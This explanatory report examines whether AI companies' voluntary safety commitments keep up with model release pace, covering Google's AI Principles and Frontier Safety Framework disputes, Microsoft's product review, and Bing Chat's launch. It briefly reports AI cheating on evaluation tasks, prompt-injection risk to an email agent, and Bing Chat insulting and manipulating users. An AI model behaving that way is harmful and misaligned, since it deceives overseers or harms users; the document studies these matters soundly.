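# Can AI companies' responsible-AI commitments keep pace with the speed of model development?

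## What AI companies promise and how fast they release models

A small group of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, builds the large AI models behind today's chatbots and coding assistants. For most of the industry's short history, hardly any laws governed how these companies tested a model before selling it. Instead, the companies made public promises about which uses they would avoid, which tests they would run and when they would hold a model back. These promises are called voluntary commitments because no law obliges the companies to make them. When companies write the rules, apply them and check their own compliance, alone or as an industry, the arrangement is called self-governance.

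The work needed to keep these promises can take longer than the time between model releases. Testing a model takes days or weeks and writing a policy can take months, while OpenAI and Anthropic now release a new model about every six or seven weeks.

### From principles to safety frameworks

The oldest promises are published principles. Google issued its AI Principles in June 2018, and Microsoft and others published similar lists at about the same time. These lists include aims such as fairness and privacy but rarely a test or a date, so outsiders can seldom show when a company has broken a principle.

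Companies developed internal ethics review to apply their principles to particular products. Their own staff assess a product or use before launch, sometimes with the power to stop it but sometimes only to advise. The principles, the reviewers and their tools together make up a responsible-AI programme.

Promises to governments came later. In July 2023 seven American companies jointly made a pledge at the White House that included testing their models before release, partly with outside experts. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had proposed a more exact kind of promise, in which companies write down in advance what they would do if a model turned out to be dangerous. The first company policy of this kind appeared in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Such a policy is usually called a frontier safety framework.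 At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would each publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks.

The core of a typical framework is an if-then commitment. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as METR reproduces it, the company first describes a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. Its "High" threshold for biology is a model that gives meaningful help to a novice, someone with only basic technical training, in making a known biological threat. If tests show that a model reaches the threshold, OpenAI promises not to deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A higher "Critical" threshold covers a model that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat. For such a model, OpenAI promises to have safeguards in place during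 development, whether or not it plans a release.

Not every framework goes this far. In METR's comparison, nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds, and nine specify when or how often the company will run its tests. Nine contain conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, but only six contain both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 (an Emirati technology group) and Microsoft. Cohere's contains neither. Only seven include a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, which matters because a careless test can make a dangerous model look harmless. The comparison covers the policies as of the end of 2025, and Anthropic has since rewritten its own.

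The wording of these commitments leaves the companies a lot of discretion. OpenAI must judge for itself when it has "sufficiently" reduced a risk. Amazon promises "appropriate safeguards" once a model crosses a threshold. Elon Musk's xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may" use. A company could meet the literal terms of such promises and still do much less than a reader would expect.

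Outsiders learn what a company did mostly from the company's own documents. A system card, or model card, comes out with a model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. A periodic risk report gives the company's argument about how large the risks from its models are, given the safeguards in place. Some companies add external review, in which people they do not employ assess their safety claims. The closest form of review uses an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to the company.

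### Everyday harms and catastrophic ones

Responsible-AI programmes and frontier frameworks mostly deal with different dangers. Responsible-AI programmes cover harms that already happen, such as a hiring tool that marks down women, a chatbot that repeats someone's private data, or an image generator that produces abusive pictures. Staff can study these harms in complaints and usage records. Frontier frameworks cover rare events on a huge scale. The three threats that METR found most often in the frameworks are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up everything else by automating AI research. Testers can't wait for a record of such events to build up, so they use stand-ins, such as exam questions about laboratory work or trials in which novices attempt a task with and without the model.

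The two kinds of promise overlap in some frameworks. Cohere's covers malicious software and child sexual exploitation along with outputs that lead to illegal discrimination, and NVIDIA's lists unlawful discrimination at scale beside biological and nuclear weapons. Most of the others leave discrimination out. OpenAI's tracks biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, so a model could pass every test in it and still treat job applicants unfairly. A company can do well on one kind of promise and badly on the other, so we can infer little about its work on bias from evidence about its bioweapons testing.

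### How often new models arrive

The table gives release dates for the main models of three companies in 2025 and 2026. The last column gives the median gap between releases, which is the middle value when the gaps are sorted by length.

| Company | Releases | Median gap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 (27 Feb 2025), GPT-4.1 (14 Apr), GPT-5 (7 Aug), GPT-5.1 (12 Nov), GPT-5.2 (11 Dec), GPT-5.3-Codex (5 Feb 2026), GPT-5.4 (5 Mar), GPT-5.5 (23 Apr) | 49 days |
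| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 Feb 2025), Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (22 May), Opus 4.1 (5 Aug), Sonnet 4.5 (29 Sep), Haiku 4.5 (15 Oct), Opus 4.5 (24 Nov), Opus 4.6 (5 Feb 2026), Sonnet 4.6 (17 Feb), Mythos Preview (7 Apr, restricted), Opus 4.7 (16 Apr), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 (9 Jun) | 42 days |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro (18 Nov 2025), 3 Flash (17 Dec), 3.1 Pro (early 2026), 3.5 Flash-Lite (21 Jul), 3.8 Flash (2 Sep), 4 Argon (30 Sep), stable versions of 4 Carbon (10 Nov), 4 Hydrogen (12 Nov) and 4 Neon (18 Nov) | 28 days, from July 2026 |

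Google's pace changed most. It released Gemini 3 Pro seven months after Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then released six models in the seventeen weeks from late July to mid-November 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic also kept releasing models after the dates in their rows. Anthropic, for instance, released Fable 5.1 twelve weeks after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 ten weeks after that.

A count like this mixes large advances with small, cheap variants, which may need less fresh testing. The gaps between Anthropic's Opus releases, from Opus 4 to Opus 4.8, were 75, 111, 73, 70 and 42 days. That is a slower pace than the full list, though the last gap is the shortest. Companies develop several models side by side and can start testing one long before they finish another, so a six-week gap doesn't mean that each model had six weeks of testing. The release dates do show the load on the people who test and review models,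 which is heavier for outsiders because they have to follow every company at once. Between 12 November 2025 and 23 April 2026, the three companies released thirteen of the models in the table, a little more than one a fortnight.

### How fast the models improve

Release dates show how often models change but not by how much. The most widely used measure of how much they change is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI agent has a given chance of success, usually 50 per cent.

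To estimate an AI's time horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long each task takes them. The AI attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the human time, and the horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50 per cent. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to the time people take, and the AI usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster. The AI's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks near that length it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

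Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since sped up. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had grown about sixfold over the previous nine months, which works out to a doubling every three and a half months. By November, using a task set that included harder tasks, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

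That figure lets us compare the models' progress with the companies' schedules. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) over *t* months. The right-hand column repeats the calculation with the older doubling time of seven months.

| Period | Growth at 3.6 months | Growth at 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| A two-week test | 1.1-fold | 1.05-fold |
| Six to seven weeks between releases | 1.3- to 1.4-fold | 1.1- to 1.2-fold |
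| A three-month reporting cycle | 1.8-fold | 1.3-fold |
| A six-month reporting cycle | 3.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| A yearly policy review | 10-fold | 3.3-fold |

The best models change very little during a two-week test, so a company that tests each model just before release doesn't risk its test becoming outdated before it ends. Documents that are updated less often do become outdated. By the end of a six-month reporting cycle, the best models have about three times the horizon of those in the last report. When a company reviews its thresholds once a year, the best models have ten times the horizon they had at the previous review.

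Tests also become too easy as models improve. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks long enough to challenge the newest models. A company that promises to test for a dangerous ability has to keep building harder tests, and that work takes longer than the two weeks before a launch.

METR's publication dates show how far an outside tester can lag behind model releases. It published a time horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5 one day after the model's release, for Opus 4.6 after 15 days, for GPT-5.4 after 36 and for Gemini 3 Pro after 77. It published the figure for GPT-5.2 on 4 February 2026, the day before OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. These delays broke no promise, since METR does not commit to covering every model. A single evaluation takes it at least one to two weeks and involves about a thousand runs, restarts when the equipment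 fails, and a check by several people for runs in which the AI cheated.

### What the time horizon leaves out

The time horizon measures the length of tasks, so a tenfold increase does not mean that a model is ten times as dangerous. The danger also depends on which tasks the model can do, who has access to it and how well the safeguards hold. The tenfold figure is best read as an indication of how out of date a year-old assessment may be.

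Even as a measure of ability, the time horizon has limits. METR warns that doubling the horizon does not double the share of work that AI can take over. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from under two hours to more than twenty. Horizons on tasks that involve viewing and operating a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for an AI, so a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This is mainly a reason not to read too much into early progress, because the leading models are now well past that range.

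The growth rate is more certain than any single time horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. An error of up to 10 per cent in the 3.6-month doubling time would put a year's growth between about eightfold and thirteenfold.

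A more serious doubt is whether the trend holds in ordinary work at all. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam (2026) compared forecasts based on METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published about how their own staff use AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the forecast horizons were 33 times longer than the real one at OpenAI and 41 times longer than the one at Google. Naam also found that the real horizon at OpenAI had grown much more slowly between June and October. METR's November update contains a similar warning about work that no computer can mark. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design evaluations that its own researchers could use, and judged none of the results good enough.

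So the 3.6-month figure probably overstates how fast AI is becoming useful in a typical office. It may be more accurate for some of the dangers the frameworks cover. An attempt to break into a computer system either works or fails, so it is much more like METR's tasks than the messy projects in Naam's data.

### Who should write the rules, and what counts as keeping pace

The case for letting companies set their own rules is based on their knowledge and speed. Their staff know how they trained a model and can study it long before its release. A company can rewrite its policy in weeks, while a legislature may need years, and all twelve frameworks in METR's comparison provide for revision. Microsoft defines its thresholds in words rather than fixed numbers for a similar reason. It says the assessment of these risks is a young and changing field, and it wants room to adapt. If abilities do grow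 several-fold in a year, rules that are slow to change will soon be out of date.

However, companies decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough, and a company that decides against release loses sales while its rivals carry on. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. One of them, Micah Carroll of OpenAI, added in a personal comment that he expects new models every couple of weeks that significantly raise the stakes of misuse, and that work to reduce the risks may not keep up. The ability to revise rules quickly is also less of an advantage than it seems, because a company that can tighten a rule in weeks can loosen it just as fast.

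To say that a commitment kept pace with a release, then, we need to know three things about it:

1. Timing: the company finished the promised work before it released the model.
2. Standard: the work was as thorough as the company had promised.
3. Effect: the result could have delayed, altered or stopped the release.

A system card published a month after launch is late, even if it is careful. A company that promises to draw out a model's full abilities but gives its testers two days may meet its deadline without testing as thoroughly as it promised. Even when a review is prompt and thorough, the people who set the launch date may be free to ignore it.

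A review's effect is the hardest of these to see from outside, because a launch can go ahead on schedule whether the review found nothing wrong or its findings were ignored. The clearest evidence of an effect is a change to the release schedule. In April 2026 Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back from the public, citing the model's ability to find security flaws in software, and nine weeks later it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards. A safety finding can evidently change a release, but this doesn't establish whether a written commitment required the change or the company's managers chose it. Outsiders have much reason to expect the same next time only if the commitment required it.

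## Google's AI Principles and the timing of its safety reports

Google published its AI Principles in June 2018 and kept their list of prohibited uses until February 2025. This provides more than six years of decisions to compare with a written commitment, a longer record than any frontier safety framework has.

### Project Maven and the four exclusions

The principles began with a staff protest. Google had developed AI for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage, and in April 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work. Dozens resigned the next month, according to *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018). Google then said it would not renew the contract, and Pichai published the principles about a week later, on 7 June.

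Seven of the principles are aims, such as benefiting society, avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety. A separate list of exclusions was more specific. In the version that Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) reproduces, the company would not design or deploy:

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm;
- weapons, or other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people or directly help others to do so;
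- surveillance technologies that violate "internationally accepted norms";
- technologies whose purpose conflicts with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Each exclusion left room for judgement. Under the first, Google could still go ahead with a risky technology if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The second covered a technology's main purpose, and Google could have argued that software for sorting drone footage was not a weapon. The third relied on norms that Google did not name. It is therefore unclear whether the exclusions would have ruled out Maven itself. The AFP story *Google rules out using artificial intelligence for weapons* reported that Pichai also said Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training and search and rescue.

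### How Google's reviewers used the principles

Google set up an internal ethics review to apply its AI Principles to particular projects. A "responsible innovation" team, which included ethicists, social scientists, human rights specialists and lawyers, handled the daily work. By Google's account, any team could ask for advice, and the reviewers also looked through upcoming research papers and product ideas. They identified the relevant principles, weighed the likely benefits and harms, and applied earlier decisions as precedents before deciding whether Google should pursue the project. Decisions that might affect several products went to a council of senior executives.

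The review had power because some of the senior experts who advised on cases could make launch decisions. By December 2018 Google had completed more than 100 reviews, or about four a week, and by the following summer it reported hundreds. Google said that most of the early cases already fitted the principles.

The best-documented exception is facial recognition. In 2018 Google decided not to offer a general-purpose facial recognition service to outside developers until it had worked through the technical and policy questions. Amazon and Microsoft were already selling such services. In its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021), Google called this a tough decision that it had made "despite potential business opportunities".

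Other reviews changed what Google released but did not block the release. One covered a research paper on a speech system that could learn a new voice from little data. The system could help people who had lost their voices, but could also help fraudsters imitate someone. The reviewers judged that the risk of misuse was limited, because the system needed better recordings than a fraudster could collect from the internet and listeners could still tell its output from a real voice. Google published the paper but not the code or models.

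Google planned Cloud AI Hub, an online library where outside organisations could share AI models. It could not check every contribution against its principles, so before launching the library it added community ratings, terms of service and a commitment to remove harmful material. Google also rewrote research on automated lip-reading to set out the technology's limits and its uses for disabled people. For another product, it commissioned a human rights assessment from the consultancy BSR. Google says the assessment shaped both the product's design and the rules for its use.

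The speech case also shows how quickly a careful finding can go out of date. The reviewers relied on two technical limits that held in 2019. Within a few years, commercial tools could copy a voice convincingly from a short recording. If reviewers clear a technology because it doesn't yet work well enough to be dangerous, they have to review it again as it improves. Google would face the same problem with its Gemini models.

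### The advisory council and the Ethical AI team

In late March 2019, Google announced an eight-person external council to advise it on hard questions under its AI Principles. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Google dissolved the council in early April, little more than a week after announcing it.

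Google's next dispute was with its own researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led the Ethical AI team. The team studied the harms of AI and was separate from the project reviewers. In late 2020, Google told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, or remove Google employees' names from it. She objected and set conditions for staying. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while Gebru said it had fired her. Mitchell searched her own emails for evidence about Gebru's treatment. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, accusing her of moving confidential files out of the company.

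In its 2021 progress report, Google wrote only that "a prominent researcher left". It said it had since made its research reviews more consistent and transparent and had appointed specialists to examine some sensitive departures. The report also presents the facial recognition decision as a success for the principles. These accounts can both be true, since Google's managers were willing to give up a product on ethical grounds but also kept control over what the company's ethics researchers could publish about its technology.

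### The 2025 revision

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the entire passage headed "AI applications we will not pursue" from its AI Principles. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) identified the change by comparing the page with earlier screenshots. Google reorganised the principles under three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative progress. It replaced the prohibitions with a promise of "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its work in line with international law and human rights (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025).

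In the blog post *Responsible AI*, Google executives Manyika and Hassabis (2025) gave the company's reasons. They wrote that AI had changed since 2018 from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology used by billions of people. They also argued that there was a global competition for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead it, and that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together, including on national security.

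The first argument explains why the old list had become hard to apply. A company that sells one model for thousands of uses can't review each use as it once reviewed a research paper. But it can still forbid a use in its contracts and terms of service, so this is a weak reason for dropping the weapons exclusion altogether. The argument about competition is more directly relevant to the change because it is a reason to want military work.

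The privacy group EPIC warned in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use* (2025) that the new language was vague enough to allow military weapons and surveillance. The old language was vague too, but it named kinds of product, so an employee or a journalist could point to a weapon and ask why Google was building it. It is much harder for outsiders to check whether Google has done the due diligence that the new language calls for.

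Google's military business has grown since then. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google a contract worth up to $200 million for AI work, and similar contracts to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. In December it chose Gemini as the first model on GenAI.mil, a service that gives Pentagon staff AI tools for tasks such as research and drafting documents. Google's old exclusions didn't rule out military work in general and might well have allowed both deals, so the deals don't show that Google has built anything it had once promised not to build.

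### What the exclusions changed while they were in force

The evidence that the principles affected Google's decisions is good for a few cases but thin overall. Facial recognition is the strongest case because Google gave up a product its rivals were selling. Another came in October 2018, when Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its AI Principles, but also that it lacked some of the required government certifications. By December 2022 it had accepted a share of the successor contract, worth up to $9 billion, with the same exclusions still in place.

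Almost everything else comes from Google's own reports, which describe a handful of cases out of hundreds. Google did not publish how many projects the reviewers rejected, how often executives overruled them or how long a review took. It also had an interest in choosing examples where the process worked. The review sometimes changed a release, but we can't say how often.

The weapons exclusion is even harder to assess. Google may have turned down weapons work that outsiders never heard about, or it may have had little to turn down. Google could delete the promise without anyone else's consent, so the exclusion didn't bind the company for long once its view of the work changed.

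On the day it removed the exclusions, Google DeepMind (2025) published a new version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The exclusions restricted what customers could use Google's AI for, while the framework sets out how Google tests the AI's abilities. Google's later disputes with its critics were mostly about its promises on testing, particularly when it publishes the results.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro: three weeks without a model card

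Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and made it free for anyone to use. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, describes it as arguably the most capable model from any company at the time. Google published nothing about its safety tests that day. On 3 April, its head of product for Gemini told the news site TechCrunch that there was no model card because the company considered the release "experimental".

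A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had run its development and "assurance" evaluations before the release, and that a report with more safety information was "forthcoming". Google first sent Fortune that statement on 2 April, and a week later it still had not published a model card. The first one appeared in mid-April, about three weeks after the release.

PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* argued that the release broke the pledge Google signed at the Seoul summit. Part of the complaint was about outside testing. Google would not tell Fortune directly whether the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had taken part. Google later confirmed to Time that it had not given the institute access before the release.

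The label "experimental" is a poor defence of the missing card. It describes how finished Google thought the product was, but the risk depends on what the model can do and who can use it, and a free public release gives a would-be attacker the same access under any label. Google's claim that it ran its evaluations before 25 March is more important. If it did, it completed the safety work in time and was late only in publishing it. But until the card appeared, outsiders had only the spokesperson's statement to rely on and could not check how thorough the tests had been.

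### The rule that Deep Think put to the test

The second dispute was about when a model has changed enough to need new tests. Google calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and it sets an alert threshold somewhat below each one. If a model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the critical level. The gap between the two thresholds is a safety buffer, and it works only if models don't improve by more than that gap from one round to the next.

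Google therefore needs a rule for unexpected jumps in capability. In version 3.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind promised a risk assessment for each new frontier model, and another for any later version with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". To spot such changes, Google said it would run general tests of skills such as coding and reasoning. The results would indicate whether the model needed a risk assessment, which includes tests for dangerous abilities.

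In *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, published on 12 February 2026, Google announced the release of "a major upgrade" to Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini spends longer reasoning about hard problems. Google opened the upgraded mode to subscribers on its Ultra plan and, for the first time, to some developers. It scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, nearly double the 45.1 per cent that the first Gemini 3 version of Deep Think had scored three months earlier, in November 2025. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1 per cent without Deep Think.

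Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies, asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model still applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. On 19 February, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card.

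Gallagher infers that the upgraded Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, which would mean that users had an unannounced frontier model for seven days. Google's statements support her inference. When it released 3.1 Pro, it said that the model's "upgraded core intelligence" had first appeared in Deep Think the week before, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*, now lists the 84.6 per cent score under that name. However, Google describes 3.1 Pro as based on Gemini 3 Pro, so the spokesperson's first answer may have been loosely true.

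Even if that answer is right, it does not settle the matter, because the rule on further assessments applies to later versions of the same model. The rule depends on whether Deep Think's performance had materially increased, and it is hard to see how Google could deny that while calling the release a major upgrade. Google had also treated earlier versions of Deep Think separately. The 2025 version had its own model card, and Google held back the first Gemini 3 version for more safety testing, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*.

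The second answer is a better defence. Version 3.0 required a further assessment but set no deadline for it and did not commit Google to publishing the result. Google kept the rule if the additional evaluations amounted to a proper risk assessment, which the model card makes fairly likely. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a full evaluation that focused on Deep Think mode and covered weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research and loss of human control. It would be difficult to do all of that in the week between the two releases. But the card gives no dates for the tests, so it doesn't prove that Google finished them before 12 February.

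Google found that the model had not reached any critical level, though it had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, as Gemini 3 Pro had. Deep Think mode did not make it better at cyberattacks. Other abilities had changed more. Its average score on a set of AI research tasks, measured against human experts, rose from 1.04 to 1.27. In one task it cut a training program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution. It also succeeded almost every time on three tests of whether a model understands its own situation, which no earlier model had solved consistently.

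So Google's tests give no sign that the early release was dangerous, but they do show why the old evaluation was a poor substitute for a new one. For a week, anyone who wanted to judge the risks of Deep Think had to rely on a report about a model that was noticeably weaker at AI research and at understanding its own situation.

### A looser rule and a longer report

Two months later Google changed the rule. Version 3.0 required it to reassess a later version of a model if performance had materially increased, because such an increase might undermine the company's reasons for thinking the model's risks acceptable. Under version 3.1, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google also considers whether it believes the increase could undermine that earlier reasoning when it decides whether a full reassessment is needed.

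In a case like Deep Think, Google could now accept that the model had improved greatly and still decide against a full assessment. The framework's list of changes mentions only "more detail on our risk management process". Nothing in the public record shows that the dispute led to the new wording. There is also a sensible reason for it, since a model that gets much better at translation may not need another test for bioweapons. But the new condition depends on what Google believes, and outsiders can't easily show that Google didn't believe what it claimed.

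Other parts of version 3.1 are stricter. Google promised to assess a new frontier model before its first external release, with an exception for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. It added lower thresholds for some dangers and stronger protection against theft of its models, and it promised to review the framework and its compliance at least once a year. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at GovAI, an AI policy research group, judged the update an improvement overall but criticised the new governance section, which does not explain who can block a release or what happens when Google's teams disagree.

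Gemini 4 Argon was the first big release under a new model name since then. Google gave it to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). It published its account of the safety work, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), on 13 October. The table compares these dates with the earlier ones.

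| Release | First users | First safety document | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March 2025 | Anyone, free of charge | Model card, mid-April | About 3 weeks |
| Deep Think upgrade, 12 February 2026 | Ultra subscribers and some developers | Gemini 3.1 Pro card, 19 February | 7 days |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 February 2026 | Public preview | Its own card, 19 February | None |
| Gemini 4 Argon, 30 September 2026 | A few cybersecurity partners | Safety post, 13 October | 13 days |

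The gap for Argon is longer than the one for Deep Think but easier to defend, because Google chose Argon's first users itself. The documents have also become much more detailed. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card has nine pages, while Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has more than ninety, with separate sections on independent testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. In 2025 the company would not tell a reporter directly whether the British government's testers had seen its best model.

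## Microsoft and Meta: internal review before launch

Microsoft and Meta both assess products for possible harms before launch, and have recently changed their reviews to handle more launches. Microsoft's review is specific to AI, while Meta reviews new features in general on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for privacy risks, harm to minors and the spread of false or violent content.

### How a product gets through Microsoft's review

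Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard is an internal policy that turns the company's AI principles into requirements for product teams. Microsoft wrote the first version in 2019 and has just rewritten it with help from more than 80 employees, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). Some requirements now apply to every AI product, and others only to certain cases, such as agents (AI systems that carry out tasks for a user).

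Before releasing a generative AI product, a Microsoft team answers a few factual questions about it. Software uses the answers to set a risk level and pick the relevant requirements. The team then tests the product and adds safeguards, and assessors check the results before release. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, also tests some of the newest and highest-impact products.

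Riskier products go through a second review, called Sensitive Uses. Three kinds of foreseeable use or misuse trigger it:

- a serious effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, such as deciding who gets health care first;
- significant physical or psychological injury;
- a restriction of human rights, such as cameras in public places that could deter people from assembling.

Microsoft told the OECD in its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission that teams must report such uses to the Office of Responsible AI, a central group that also defines which uses the company restricts. The office's reviewers then work with the team on the product's risks and safeguards.

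Microsoft generally describes the reviewers' input as guidance. Difficult questions go to a Responsible AI Council led by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. The other members are senior executives from engineering, sales and the rest of the business. They have the authority to stop a product, but many also run the divisions that want to sell it.

Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft handled nearly 2,500 generative AI cases, about 48 a week, and more than 450 Sensitive Uses cases, about nine a week. The Sensitive Uses team has processed just over 1,900 submissions since 2019, so almost a quarter of them came in the latest year. More than 30 per cent of that year's cases involved agents or similar tools.

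At this volume, specialists can't look closely at most products. The AI Red Team carried out just over 100 operations in 2025, 50% more than the year before but few compared with the number of releases. The review process therefore depends heavily on whether the opening questions identify the products that need specialist attention.

The case counts show how much work the reviewers did but not how often they delayed or rejected a product. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports that Microsoft has said it declined to build some applications. In 2019, for example, Smith said the company had refused to supply facial recognition for a Californian police force's cars and body cameras.

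### Emotion recognition and more recent changes

In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would stop offering software that claimed to read people's emotions from their faces, along with tools that guessed age and gender. It closed these features to new customers at once and gave existing customers a year to stop using them. Natasha Crampton, who heads the Office of Responsible AI, said experts inside and outside the company had pointed to the lack of scientific agreement on what "emotions" are, and to doubts about whether such inferences hold across regions and groups. Microsoft made an exception for Seeing AI, its app for blind people.

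This was a real effect, since Microsoft gave up features that customers were using, but it came very late. Microsoft had first offered emotion recognition to developers in 2015, more than six years before it decided that it shouldn't sell the features. Google made its decision on facial recognition before it had a general-purpose service to withdraw.

Microsoft's latest report describes smaller changes, but the company made them before general release. One concerned MAI-Image-1, an image generator that Microsoft launched in late 2025. Testers found that it might draw children when the user hadn't asked for any, for instance in a picture of people on a trampoline. The team made the safety filter more sensitive and accepted that it would also block some harmless pictures.

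Copilot Health, a chatbot that can use a person's medical records, went through a Sensitive Uses review. One risk was that users would leave out important details, such as a recent long-haul flight when asking about calf pain. Microsoft designed the chatbot to ask follow-up questions, and more than 250 clinicians helped test it. In May 2026 the company released it to a limited group of American adults.

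Another review covered Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and arrange meetings. One of the main worries was that hidden instructions in a web page or document could trick the agent into doing something its user didn't want. Cowork now warns users of suspected attempts. It also asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission. Microsoft released it to early users in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June.

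Each of these products reached users with extra protections, so the review process evidently has practical effects. But Microsoft chose the examples, and none describes reviewers refusing a launch that a product team wanted. We can therefore learn little from them about what happens when a safety concern threatens an important launch date. The record of Bing Chat is more useful for that.

### Bing Chat's first weeks

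Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a chatbot built into its search engine, on 7 February 2023. It ran on an early version of GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, and was at first available only to a limited group of users.

Microsoft had tested the chatbot before launch. In a paper for the British government's AI summit later that year, Microsoft (2023) described extensive red-teaming of the model with OpenAI, followed by many rounds of testing on the chatbot itself. Some testers tried to make it fail, while others used it as an ordinary person would. The company also developed new ways to measure harmful content and answers that the search results didn't support.

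Even so, the chatbot soon became hostile to some users. It insulted Matt O'Brien, an Associated Press reporter, and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, according to NPR (2023). It told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that its real name was Sydney, that it loved him and that he was unhappily married.

Microsoft said a week after the launch that very long conversations could confuse the model, and that it hadn't fully foreseen people chatting to a search engine for entertainment. Ten days after the launch, it limited each conversation to five turns, and it later relaxed the limit. Microsoft could presumably have set the same limit before the launch if its reviewers had known that long conversations were the problem. The reviewers had spent a lot of effort on attackers and false answers but, it seems, much less on how the chatbot would behave in long conversations, such as the two-hour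 one it had with a journalist.

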